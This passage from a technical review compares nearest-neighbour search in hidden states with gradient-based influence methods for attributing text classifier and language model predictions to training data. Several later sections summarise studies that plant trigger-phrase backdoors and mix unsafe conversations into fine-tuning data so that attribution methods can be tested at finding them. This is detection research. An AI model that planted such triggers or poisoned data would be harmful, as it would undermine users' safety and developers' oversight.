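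Setting these dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's word predictions, even though they strongly affected similarity. This mismatch was smaller in BERT. The dimensions' values depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. Neighbours chosen this way may therefore share a feature that the model hardly uses, which would make them a poor explanation of its prediction. The experiments covered single tokens in models without fine-tuning, so the effect could be weaker for a pooled vector from a fine-tuned classifier.

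A made-up example with three dimensions shows how the ranking goes wrong. The first two dimensions carry meaning and the third is oversized. The input is *q* = (1, 1, 20), and there are two training texts, *a* = (1, 1, 5) and *b* = (−1, −1, 20). In the dimensions that carry meaning, *a* matches the input exactly and *b* is its opposite. Yet

$$\cos(q,a)=\frac{1+1+100}{\sqrt{402}\,\sqrt{27}}\approx 0.979 \qquad \cos(q,b)=\frac{-1-1+400}{402}\approx 0.990$$

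so *b* comes out as the nearer neighbour. Standardising replaces each value *x* by $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension over the training set. Suppose the first two dimensions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the third has mean 15 and standard deviation 10. The vectors become *q* = (1, 1, 0.5), *a* = (1, 1, −1) and *b* = (−1, −1, 0.5), and

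$$\cos(q,a)\approx 0.58 \qquad \cos(q,b)\approx -0.78$$

which puts *a* first. Subtracting the mean alone would not have been enough here. It gives −0.91 for *a* and 0.85 for *b*, because the third dimension still varies far more than the others. Timkey and van Schijndel saw the same thing in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where subtracting the mean did little. Full standardisation was the best of the corrections they tried, and brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer.

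### Whitening, contrastive training and newer models

Standardising treats each dimension separately, so if two dimensions rise and fall together, the same information still counts twice. Whitening subtracts the mean and multiplies the vectors by a matrix chosen so that every dimension has variance 1 and no two dimensions are correlated.

Whitening does not always help, because a high-variance direction may contain what the user wants to explain. In a fine-tuned sentiment classifier, for example, much of the variance between text vectors could come from the difference between positive and negative texts. Whitening would shrink that difference by giving every direction the same variance, and the neighbour vote might then agree with the classifier less often. Measuring the agreement rate on held-out texts before and after whitening, or a similar correction, would show whether this happens.

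Contrastive training changes the encoder itself, as MoCo does for images, but uses related texts in place of altered copies of a picture. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* applies this to negation by fine-tuning on sets of three texts written by a language model. Because contrastive training produces a different network, it can supply a better separate encoder but cannot repair the hidden states of a classifier already in use.

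*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured the extent of the problem in 19 encoders, some trained contrastively and some not. The table shows six of them, and its third column gives the largest dimension's share of the total variance.

| Encoder | Contrastive training | Variance in one dimension | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 41.1% | 0.996 |
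| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 15.0% | 0.572 |
| BERT-base | no | 1.5% | 0.549 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 2.6% | 0.406 |
| E5-large | yes | 0.2% | 0.696 |
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.3% | 0.016 |

Parupudi classed an encoder as crowded if one dimension held more than 1% of the variance. On seven datasets of sentence pairs, cosines from the nine crowded encoders had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with the correct similarity labels, compared with 0.60 for the other ten encoders. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance raised the crowded encoders' correlation to 0.42, while removing ten random directions had almost no effect. In the other ten encoders, removing the top ten directions slightly lowered the correlation, so those directions carried useful information.

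The average cosine between random sentences is a poor predictor of whether cosine will work well. For E5-large it is about 0.7, but no dimension dominates, and cosine works well. Gao and colleagues likewise found that E5-large places sentences much closer together than BGE or mpnet does, although the three perform about equally well in practice.

The newest encoders in Parupudi's comparison date from 2024, so it gives only indirect evidence about the embedding models of 2025 and 2026. Contrastive training seems to remove most of the trouble with dominant dimensions, but E5-Mistral-7B is an exception, and BGE still has the length effect that Liu and Shu measured. Dominant dimensions remain a severe problem in the raw hidden states of Qwen2.5, a much larger and more recent language model than GPT-2. Users of a newer model can check for the problem with a few lines of code that compute the share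 of variance in its largest dimension.

### Which layer?

Several studies treat the last layers of language models as too specialised to give good embeddings, and Ding and colleagues use a middle layer chosen on separate validation data. Late layers seem worse partly because of the oversized dimensions. After standardisation, Timkey and van Schijndel found that late layers matched human similarity judgements about as well as middle ones, or better. Higher layers do take in more of the context, and Ethayarajh found that a word's hidden states in different sentences become less alike in those layers.

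Work on gradient-based attribution offers a separate argument against the last layer. To save computation, many attribution methods use only the gradients of the last layer's parameters. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that this gives misleading scores for text. Suppose 100 training texts each push a parameter up by 1 and 99 each push it down by 1. The parameter moves by only 1, yet each of the 199 texts appears to have a sizeable effect. Yeh and colleagues call this cancellation, and measure it by dividing the total size of the pushes by the distance the parameter moves. In a small news classifier, 102 bias parameters (constants that the network adds whatever the input) received slightly more total push than the other 21,000 or so parameters, but moved only a sixth as far. They found more cancellation in the last layer than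 in the first, and attribute this to logic that many examples share.

They propose using the first layer instead, the table of word vectors. For a test text *x* and a training text *x′*, the score adds up gradient dot products over the words that both contain:

$$\sum_{w\,\in\, x\,\cap\, x'} g_w(x)\cdot g_w(x')$$

Here $g_w(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on *x* with respect to the vector of word *w*. The gradient passes back through every layer, so it depends on the word's context, not just on the word itself. In one example, the term for "not" was 0.34 when both sentences used it to express not liking something, and −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only". In tests that deleted training texts and retrained the model, the method had four to ten times the effect of last-layer methods.

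This weakens the case for treating last-layer neighbours as evidence of influence, because Hanawa and colleagues showed by calculation that last-layer gradient scores contain the similarity of the final hidden states as a factor. It doesn't support using first-layer *hidden states*, which are just word vectors without any context. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim to models in which every layer is trained to produce a single classification score. The claim may not hold where only the last layer is fine-tuned or where the model generates text.

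Later work has weakened the case for the first layer. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) added wrong labels to eight text datasets and fine-tuned four language models. They then removed the 30% of training examples that each method scored lowest, and retrained. A layer's cancellation had little or no correlation with the resulting accuracy. Early and middle attention layers usually gave the best results in the larger models, while scores from the final classification layer did worst when averaged over the validation texts. But replacing the average with a vote across validation texts on which training examples to remove moved the final layer from twelfth to first place on Mistral-7B for one of the methods. So some of the final layer's poor reputation comes from how researchers combined the scores. On Llama-3.2-1B, no gradient method with averaged scores beat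 removing examples at random.

These experiments tested how well gradients identify bad training data for a whole validation set, which is a different task from explaining one prediction with hidden states, so they don't show which layer is best for a neighbour search. The best way to choose a layer is to standardise each one and measure how often its neighbour vote matches the model's prediction on held-out texts.

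### The model's own states, a separate encoder or word counts

The neighbours also depend on where the vectors come from. Suppose a classifier labels the film review "A waste of a talented cast" negative. A search in the classifier's own hidden states might find other disappointed reviews, including some that share no words with it. A separate embedding model might return reviews about actors, both favourable and unfavourable. A search by word counts would look for "waste", "talented" and "cast".

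As with images, only the first list depends on the classifier, so only it can show which training texts the classifier represents similarly. The second list shows similarity according to an unrelated model, though it may still contain influential examples, as MoCo's neighbours did.

Word counts make the most modest claim and the easiest to check. A common scheme, TF-IDF, gives each word in a text the weight

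$$\text{count of the word in the text}\times\log\frac{\text{number of training texts}}{\text{number of training texts that contain the word}}$$

so that rare words count for more. The ranking formula BM25 refines this idea. Users can see exactly which words produced a match, and near-copies of the input are easy to find. But the method misses synonyms, and repeated wording can mislead it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, inspected the neighbours of training examples for chat models and found that BM25 often matched them on recurring instructions and persona descriptions. Hidden states and a separate embedding model more often grouped examples by the behaviour they taught. Both sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, which have little in common as topics.

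The three sources can rank the same training texts differently. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores for two training texts could predict which of the two another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Across 35 fine-tuned language models, word-overlap methods and separate embedding models predicted each other's choices with more than 65% accuracy in some pairings, but no pairing of either with the models' own hidden states reached that level. Searching with BM25 or a downloaded encoder takes less compute, but it is therefore a poor substitute for searching the model's own hidden states.

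## Do the neighbours explain a text classifier's decisions?

Text classifiers with a fixed set of labels are the closest counterpart to the image experiments. As with images, a vote among neighbours in a classifier's own hidden states is usually about as accurate as the classifier. Inspecting the neighbours has also revealed wrong labels and shortcuts in training data. It is much less clear whether the neighbours caused the predictions. The strongest apparent evidence that they did comes from a test that a method can pass without measuring influence.

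### Early studies, 2018 to 2022

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied Papernot and McDaniel's multi-layer method to text. Working before transformers became dominant, they used a recurrent network (which reads a text word by word) and a convolutional one. They got fixed-size vectors from the final hidden state or by max pooling, and retrieved 75 neighbours at each layer. On five tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews, replacing the network's output with the neighbours' vote changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

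A sixth task was natural language inference, where the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the recurrent network was right on 81.2% of pairs and the neighbours' vote on 81.0%. The paper reports no agreement rate, and neither do Dong and colleagues.

For both film reviews and SNLI, Wallace and colleagues retrieved no training examples that a person could interpret, whereas the images Papernot and McDaniel retrieved were easy to interpret. Using the neighbours to score words worked better. The method deletes a word, repeats the search, and measures how far the share of neighbours with the predicted label falls. If 360 of 375 neighbours have the predicted label "contradiction" and only 240 do after "nobody" is deleted, "nobody" scores 0.96 − 0.64 = 0.32.

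In film reviews averaging 20 words, this highlighted 3.7 words per review, compared with 5.8 for the same procedure using the network's own confidence. It also coped better with context. In 66 positive reviews containing phrases like "terribly impressive", the confidence method ranked "terribly" as nearly the most negative word (1.7 on average, where 1 is the most negative), while the neighbour method ranked it 7.9. On SNLI, it gave high scores to words that other researchers had identified as annotation artefacts, superficial patterns that give away the label. In contradictions, for example, the word "cat" had an average importance rank of 1.4, compared with 3.6 for the confidence method. The method fails when a text is repetitive. If a review expresses praise in four ways, deleting one of them barely changes the neighbours, so no word gets a high score. (Whether people find highlighted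 words more useful than example texts is a question for user studies.)

With transformers the neighbours became readable, even for natural language inference. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, used the last-layer hidden state of BERT's and RoBERTa's start marker, which worked better than mean or max pooling. They standardised each dimension and gave a neighbour at squared distance $d_i$ the weight

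$$w_i=\frac{e^{-d_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

where a smaller *T* concentrates the vote on the closest texts. The vote replaced the network's prediction only when the network's confidence was below a threshold. This never lowered accuracy on their test sets, and the largest gain was from 44.4% to 47.9%. But a vote can only improve on a network by disagreeing with it, so these gains are not evidence that neighbours explain the network.

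The neighbours of mistakes were more informative. One premise described a man jumping and mentioned a white shirt and an orange shirt. BERT, trained on 1,666 SNLI pairs, wrongly predicted that this contradicted the hypothesis that his feet are not touching the ground. The pair's four nearest neighbours were all contradictions that mentioned colours, and LIME, which scores words by altering the input, confirmed that BERT was relying on colour words. Rajani and colleagues then trained BERT on a larger set that included pairs annotators had minimally edited to flip the label. BERT now classified this pair correctly but made new mistakes. The neighbours of one new mistake were contradictions containing "not". The edited data had raised the share of pairs with "not" from about 37% to 60%, and accuracy on entailed pairs with a negation fell by 10%.

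Neighbours also helped to find wrong labels. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training pairs, then flagged a pair whenever it was the nearest neighbour of a validation example and its label differed from BERT's prediction for that example. This method flagged 73% of the mislabelled pairs, and 84% of the pairs it flagged were mislabelled. Finding as many by checking pairs in order of training loss required going through about 65% of the training set.

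Rajani and colleagues also retrained BERT without the 10% of training examples that came up most often as neighbours. Its accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed a random 10%. This shows that frequently retrieved examples matter to the classifier as a whole, perhaps because they are typical of their class. Rajani and colleagues took it as confirmation that a particular prediction is closely tied to its neighbours, but the experiment doesn't test individual explanations.

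Halder, Krapac and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Specific Embeddings for Ante-Hoc Explainable Text Classification*, avoided the gap between vote and network by making the vote the classifier. They trained BERT on pairs of texts *a* and *b* with the loss

$$\big(\cos(e_a,e_b)-y\big)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the two texts have the same label and 0 if not. A majority vote among the nearest training texts then gives the prediction. On six datasets, its accuracy was within 0.8 points of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, slightly ahead on four and slightly behind on two.

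Here too, the neighbours revealed faulty data. The classifier labelled "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" as a question about a number, which counted as an error because the official label was "entity". But the nearest training questions, about a Californian gas tax and the fine for having a dog on a beach, all had the label "number", so the official label was probably wrong. Another search found duplicate training questions.

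Because the stored texts' labels determine the prediction, adding or deleting a text can change it without retraining. Halder and colleagues left one of four news topics out of training, then added its texts to the search index. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 91.7%, close to the 93.6% they got by training on all four topics. A text's influence as a neighbour is therefore easy to check, but the text may also have affected the encoder during training, and measuring that effect still requires retraining.

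### Hidden states against influence functions

Hidden-state similarity appeared to beat gradient-based attribution outright in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral, language models with about seven billion parameters each, on three datasets with known classes. In Emotion, the model names the feeling that a sentence expresses. In Grammars, it applies one of ten transformations to a sentence, such as reversing the word order, and in MathQA it solves one of ten types of arithmetic problem. Each method ranked the training texts for each validation text, and Li and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked text came from the same class as the validation text. The similarity method compared the final layer's hidden states for the last token of each text.

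| Dataset | Model | Chance | Hidden-state similarity | Best influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Llama-2 | 20% | 88.5% | 33.2% |
| Emotion | Mistral | 20% | 92.2% | 43.8% |
| Grammars | Llama-2 | 10% | 100% | 39.0% |
| Grammars | Mistral | 10% | 100% | 54.1% |
| MathQA | Llama-2 | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MathQA | Mistral | 10% | 100% | 96.0% |

Hidden-state similarity also performed best when they looked for the training data behind harmful generated answers. They concluded that influence functions perform poorly on large language models because the approximations to the inverse Hessian are crude, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and changes in a model's parameters need not match changes in its behaviour. They considered the last reason the most fundamental. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful data moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning on harmless data (0.13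 in both cases), but only the harmful data destroyed its safety training.

That last argument is weak, because distance ignores direction. Two models can move equally far in different directions and end up behaving very differently. Influence functions account for direction when they multiply the gradients of two examples.

The comparison may also have been unfair to gradient-based methods. None of the three influence methods normalised the gradients. Gradient cosine, which does, would have been a stronger baseline, since Hanawa and colleagues had found it more reliable on images. Vitel and Chhabra also object that Li and colleagues averaged scores over all layers, when choosing particular layers might have worked better.

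### Why finding the right class proves little

The test itself is a bigger problem, because Li and colleagues assume that the most influential training texts are the ones in the same class as the validation text. If the classifier is right 92% of the time, a method that returns a random training text with the predicted label will also find the right class 92% of the time, even though it has no information about which text influenced the prediction.

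Hidden-state similarity can succeed in much the same way, because fine-tuning pulls texts with the same label together, as training does with images. Halder and colleagues explicitly trained their model to do this. Two of their training questions, one about the Great Lakes and one about a Paris landmark, have a cosine similarity of only 0.28 in a general-purpose encoder, but the training pushes that similarity towards 1 because both questions ask for a location.

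Each MathQA class has 90 training texts, and in both models all 90 from the right class ranked above every text from the other nine classes. This does not show which of the 90 texts, if any, the prediction depended on. The grouping by class may not even come from fine-tuning, since every MathQA class is a single question template with different numbers, and a search for shared words would probably do as well. The grouping was weaker for Emotion. In Llama-2, only 48% of the 150 highest-ranked texts came from the right class, although the top one usually did.

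Even with this grouping, neighbours within a class can share more than their label. Halder and colleagues trained an encoder on six broad question types, then used a nearest-neighbour vote to assign questions to 50 finer ones. The vote was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for an encoder trained on all 50, so the embedding had kept many distinctions that were not in its training labels. The similarity can also be unhelpful. For one of the chat-model examples that Schoenegger and Roth inspected, the hidden-state neighbours shared the format of the answer but not its meaning.

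An encoder with no access to the model can also pass the class test. When Sun and colleagues applied the test to a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, a general-purpose text encoder found training examples with the right safety label more often than LoGra, a gradient-based method.

Failing the test doesn't prove a method is bad at measuring influence either. Suppose a model has to replace the vowels in a sentence with asterisks. Training texts with all the vowels deleted belong to another class in Grammars, but they could still help the model learn which letters are vowels. A method that ranked one of them first would lose a point, even though that text may have influenced the model most.

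Li and colleagues tried to check whether the texts they found were influential. They pooled the top-ranked texts for all validation examples, fine-tuned new models on this subset alone, and measured accuracy. Subsets chosen by hidden states produced more accurate models on Emotion and Grammars, while all methods did about equally well on MathQA. But any subset with good examples of every class should produce a decent classifier. They did not remove the neighbours from the full training set, so the experiment could not show whether any prediction depended on them.

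*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It searches a model's own representations for training data that the model represents as similar, and it explicitly makes no claim about influence.

### What happens when the neighbours are removed

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, ran a retraining experiment, which the class test does not include. They fine-tuned BERT on film-review sentiment (SST) and on natural language inference (MNLI, using 10,000 training pairs). For each of 50 test texts, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much the probability of the original prediction fell. The gradient methods used only the last layer's parameters.

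| Ranking | SST, 50 removed | SST, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Neighbours, Euclidean distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Neighbours, cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |

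Neighbours did about as well as gradient-based methods overall. On MNLI, they did better when 50 examples were removed, but the influence function and the dot product were clearly better with 500 removed. Removing 50 examples had a small effect whichever method chose them, and a typical explanation shows far fewer than 50. The comparison also lacks a baseline that removes random examples of the predicted class.

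The similarity and gradient rankings were only modestly correlated, yet removing either method's top 500 examples from SST cut the model's confidence by roughly half or a little less. Different sets of examples can evidently have similar effects, so a large drop shows that a set matters, but not that it is *the* reason for the prediction.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether neighbours reveal a known shortcut: inference models tend to predict entailment when two sentences share many words, even if their meanings differ. For test pairs that BERT got wrong in this way, they measured the word overlap between the two sentences of the top-ranked training pair. It averaged 0.56 for cosine neighbours in BERT's own hidden states and 0.55 for the gradient cosine, but only 0.38 for neighbours from a separate sentence encoder, slightly below the 0.40 of random pairs. The separate encoder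 missed the shortcut because it matched sentences by subject, which is a good reason to search the classifier's own states when debugging. Searching those states is also fast. Scoring the training set for one test text took under 0.0001 seconds, compared with about five minutes for an influence function covering BERT's top five layers.

Another way to judge influence is to find a set of training examples whose removal flips the prediction. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) does this with influence functions for simple classifiers. With BERT features as input, one version of its algorithm proposed such a set for 79% of film reviews, and retraining confirmed the flip for 76%. On a dataset of essays, with word counts as input, it found a working set for only 12%. Many predictions may therefore not depend on any small set of training texts, or at least none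 that this method can find.

The strictest recent comparison is less favourable to neighbours. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* tests attribution methods by removing training examples of the same class as the test example and retraining a BERT classifier for textual entailment. Hidden-state similarity was one of the baselines. An influence-function method did best when few examples were removed, which is the case that matters most for a short explanation.

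Planted training examples make explanations easier to check because the experimenters know which examples cause a behaviour. Li and colleagues planted examples that made a model give harmful answers to prompts with a trigger phrase, and hidden-state similarity ranked an example with the right trigger first at least 95% of the time. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports much less stable results with planted triggers. In two of its experiments, hidden-state similarity averaged 0.26 and 0.63 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Both scores varied by about 0.24 between training seeds, so a single fine-tuning run could make the method look excellent or little better than chance.

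## Do the neighbours identify the training data behind a language model's output?

Nearest-neighbour search is good at finding training text that resembles a language model's output, and often finds text that states the same fact, but it is worse at finding the text that caused that output. In most experiments that delete selected training examples and retrain the model, deleting the examples chosen by gradient-based methods changes the output more than deleting the nearest neighbours. But gradient-based methods also have serious weaknesses, and on some tasks hidden-state similarity finds the relevant examples equally well or better.

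### What is lost when the model writes text

A classifier makes one prediction per text, using the same short list of labels as its training examples, whereas a language model predicts every token from tens of thousands of possibilities. In a paragraph about the history of Warsaw, a date may come from one document, a name from another and the grammar from millions. Tracing the whole paragraph to particular training texts makes little sense, so most experiments trace a short fact, often a single word.

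Training documents also have no label for the neighbours to vote on. In principle the neighbours could vote on each next token, because the training text supplies the correct one at every position, but this requires storing a hidden state for every position. C4, a collection of web pages that one of the experiments below uses, has about 160 billion tokens. At 4,096 values per hidden state and two bytes per value, the vectors would take up about 1.3 petabytes. Most studies instead store one pooled vector per document, which doesn't correspond to any particular prediction.

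Without a vote among the neighbours, there is no agreement rate to measure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses a weaker standard, which treats similarity scores as meaningful if they come from the encoder used in the model's prediction. This guarantees that the neighbours reflect the model's representation, but not that they could reproduce its output.

The retraining test is also harder to run, since pretraining a large language model even once is expensive. Researchers either fine-tune a model on a small dataset, which is practical to repeat, or look for a substitute for retraining that takes less compute.

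### Stating a fact and causing an answer

Suppose a model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA". A training document gives *factual support* if this answer follows from its contents. It has *influence* if the model would have been less likely to give the answer without training on that document. A document that places the college in Minnesota gives factual support, but it may have had little influence if the model had already learned to associate the word "College" with the United States.

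In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences. They kept only questions that it answered incorrectly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards, so that it had probably learned those facts from the sentences stating them. Each method had to pick these sentences out from a few hundred distractors, including the 100 sentences that BM25 ranked highest.

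Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A method gets 1 for a question if a correct sentence comes first, 1/2 if the first correct one comes second, and so on, and the MRR is the average over all questions. BM25 scored 0.78 without access to the model. Similarity between the model's hidden states scored 0.64. TracIn, which adds up gradient cosines from several points during training, scored 0.49 with gradients from fine-tuning and 0.62 with gradients from pretraining. Hidden-state similarity worked best at the first layer, before the vectors take in any context, so much of its success came from matching words.

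The order reversed when Akyürek and colleagues made shared wording much less useful as a clue. They invented 5,000 entities, gave each one several names (such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity"), and paraphrased the relations between them. On this data, 52% of BM25's top ten were correct, compared with 97% for hidden-state similarity and 99.5% for TracIn. *FASTTRACK* (2024) also reports that paraphrasing questions about real facts sharply reduced BM25's precision and recall.

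The invented facts also avoid a problem that Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. mT5 had seen all of Wikipedia during pretraining, so it may already have partly learned many of the real facts. Fine-tuning on a sentence then changes the model little, and the sentence's gradient is small even though it states exactly the right fact.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured support and influence separately for an eight-billion-parameter model they had pretrained on C4. For each of 5,415 facts, every method searched all 365 million passages. A second model judged whether the retrieved passages supported the fact. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one extra step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They call this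 a tail-patch test and average the result over each method's top ten passages.

| Ranking | MRR for factual support | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Neighbours from Gecko, a separate text encoder | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |

TrackStar, the paper's own method, compares gradients by cosine similarity, with corrections that reduce the weight of directions shared by all the test questions. Gecko's neighbours were much better at supporting the facts, but raised the answer's probability only about a quarter as much as TrackStar's did. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences that the dataset's partly automatic labels link to the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%.

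The tail-patch test suits gradient methods, because a gradient dot product estimates the effect of one more training step. Even so, the plain dot product scored worst of all, because it kept retrieving long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. The test measures which examples would change the finished model now, and these may differ from the examples that originally taught it the fact. The study leaves out the model's own hidden states, so its evidence about neighbours applies only to those found with a separate encoder.

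Many of the passages TrackStar ranks highest could help a model guess a fact but don't state it. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. That passage may have helped the model learn that the name is Ethiopian. For a question about the origin of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage listed a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Other results look like noise, such as a podcast page retrieved for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

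TrackStar retrieved supporting passages more often for larger models and for models later in training. Chang and colleagues suggest that better models rely more on text that states the fact. If that trend continues beyond the largest model they tested, which had eight billion parameters, the passages that state a fact and the passages that influence a model's output should overlap more in today's models.

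### A benchmark that breaks the overlap in wording

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes a fact-tracing task in which matching words helps much less. They chose 20 answers that recur in a set of factual prompts and replaced each with a fixed wrong answer in half of its training examples. In one altered example, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. After fine-tuning, the model also completed "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". The task is to search 5,473 training examples for the ones in which Canada replaced Italy. The prompts about the cheese and the man share almost no words.

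Recall@50 is the share of these examples that a method ranks in its top 50. Jiao and colleagues also ran a retraining test. They deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each answer, retrained the model, and counted how often it still gave the false answer. LESS, in the last row, rescales the gradients as the training algorithm does, then computes their cosine similarity.

| Ranking | Recall@50, Pythia-1B | Recall@50, Llama-3.2-1B | Recall@50, Llama-3.1-8B | False answers left, Pythia-1B | False answers left, Llama-3.2-1B | False answers left, Llama-3.1-8B |
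|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |

Hidden-state similarity has much lower recall than the gradient cosine in Pythia-1B but about the same recall in Llama-3.1-8B, probably because the larger model had already learned more. The cheese and the man are similar only in being Italian, and a network can't represent that similarity unless it has learned something about them. Before fine-tuning on these facts, the three models answered 24%, 51% and 86% of the questions correctly, and the recall of hidden-state similarity rises in the same order. Gradients depend on every layer and on the model's error, so they may pick up traces too weak to show in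 the last layer's hidden state. This is a guess from three models, which differ in family as well as size.

The two methods tie on recall, but the examples they find differ greatly in influence. Llama-3.1-8B still gave the false answer in 1% of cases after the examples ranked highest by gradient cosine were deleted, compared with 20% after the nearest neighbours were deleted. Recall@50 counts every relevant example equally, but the model may depend on some much more than others.

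Retraining alone might have changed some answers in the deletion tests, because Jiao and colleagues selected questions to which the original model always gave the false answer. They report no random deletions for comparison. LESS also did no better than hidden-state similarity on the 8B model, so the 1% may be partly due to chance.

They found a similar difference between support and influence on real facts from the dataset of Akyürek and colleagues. With Llama-3.1-8B, recall@50 for the sentences that stated the facts was 0.87 for BM25, 0.37 for hidden-state similarity and 0.04 for LESS. Yet deleting the top ten examples from LESS had the largest effect. The retrained model then answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% after deleting those from BM25 and 40% after deleting those from hidden-state similarity.

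### Look-alikes that teach the opposite

*DATE-LM* also tests whether a method can find toxic training data. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 ordinary ones and ranked them all by similarity to a few held-out unsafe examples. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe conversation ranks above every ordinary one. A random ranking would score below 0.01.

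On Llama-3.1-8B, hidden-state similarity scored 0.989, averaged over three unsafe datasets. LESS scored 0.627, and Wildguard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, scored 0.827. When Jiao and colleagues added harmless look-alikes, conversations in which the user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses, the score for hidden-state similarity fell to 0.585 and Wildguard's fell to 0.817.

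Hidden-state similarity probably did worse in the harder version because it depended mostly on the request. A search that recognised every harmful request but could not tell a harmful reply from a refusal would rank the 97 unsafe conversations and 66 refusals in ToxicChat, one of the three datasets, at the top in random order. It would score about 97/163, or 0.60, and hidden-state similarity scored 0.602. On the other two datasets, such a search would score 0.35 and 0.41, but hidden-state similarity scored 0.64 and 0.51, so there the hidden states did contain some information about the reply. The near-perfect score in the easier version came mostly from recognising the request, which was enough because every harmful request in that version had a harmful reply.

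Confusing a refusal with an unsafe conversation is a serious mistake for attribution, because the two train the model to do opposite things. Image neighbours have the same weakness, since they can show which training examples are relevant without showing whether they help or harm. Limiting the search to the predicted class removes much of the problem for classifiers, but generated text has no such classes.

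With the look-alikes added, both gradient-based methods scored below hidden-state similarity on the 8B model, with 0.442 for gradient cosine and 0.372 for LESS. For finding unsafe data for a person to review, hidden-state neighbours are the best of the three methods, but a trained safety classifier is better still.

But finding unsafe data is another version of the class test that Li and colleagues used, and it does not measure influence. Jiao and colleagues also retrained the models after deleting the 30 conversations that each method ranked highest in the version without look-alikes. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the models gave fewer unsafe answers after losing the conversations ranked highest by LESS than after losing those ranked highest by hidden-state similarity. This was true even for the 8B model, where LESS had been far worse at finding the unsafe conversations.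 But the individual figures are noisy. On one dataset, deleting the neighbours *raised* the 8B model's rate of unsafe answers from 60% to 74%.

### Rankings that disagree but perform alike

Methods that do about equally well on a benchmark can rank training examples very differently. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five tasks. For every combination of model and task, the methods scored 1,000 training documents. Gradient-based scores had a negligible rank correlation with scores from separate embedding models, and agreed weakly with scores from the models' own hidden states. The pattern held for models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

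Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can still perform alike because many applications need only relative judgements. Choosing training data, for example, may only require knowing which of two documents matters more, and two methods might agree on many such pairs even if their full rankings differ. They leave testing this hypothesis to future work.

Their evidence for it is thin where gradients and embeddings are concerned. No such pairing predicted more than 65% of the other's choices between two documents, while methods of the same kind often exceeded 75%. There is also a mathematical difficulty. For a single test text, Kendall's τ, one of the rank correlations they used, depends directly on agreement about pairs:

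$$\tau = 2a-1$$

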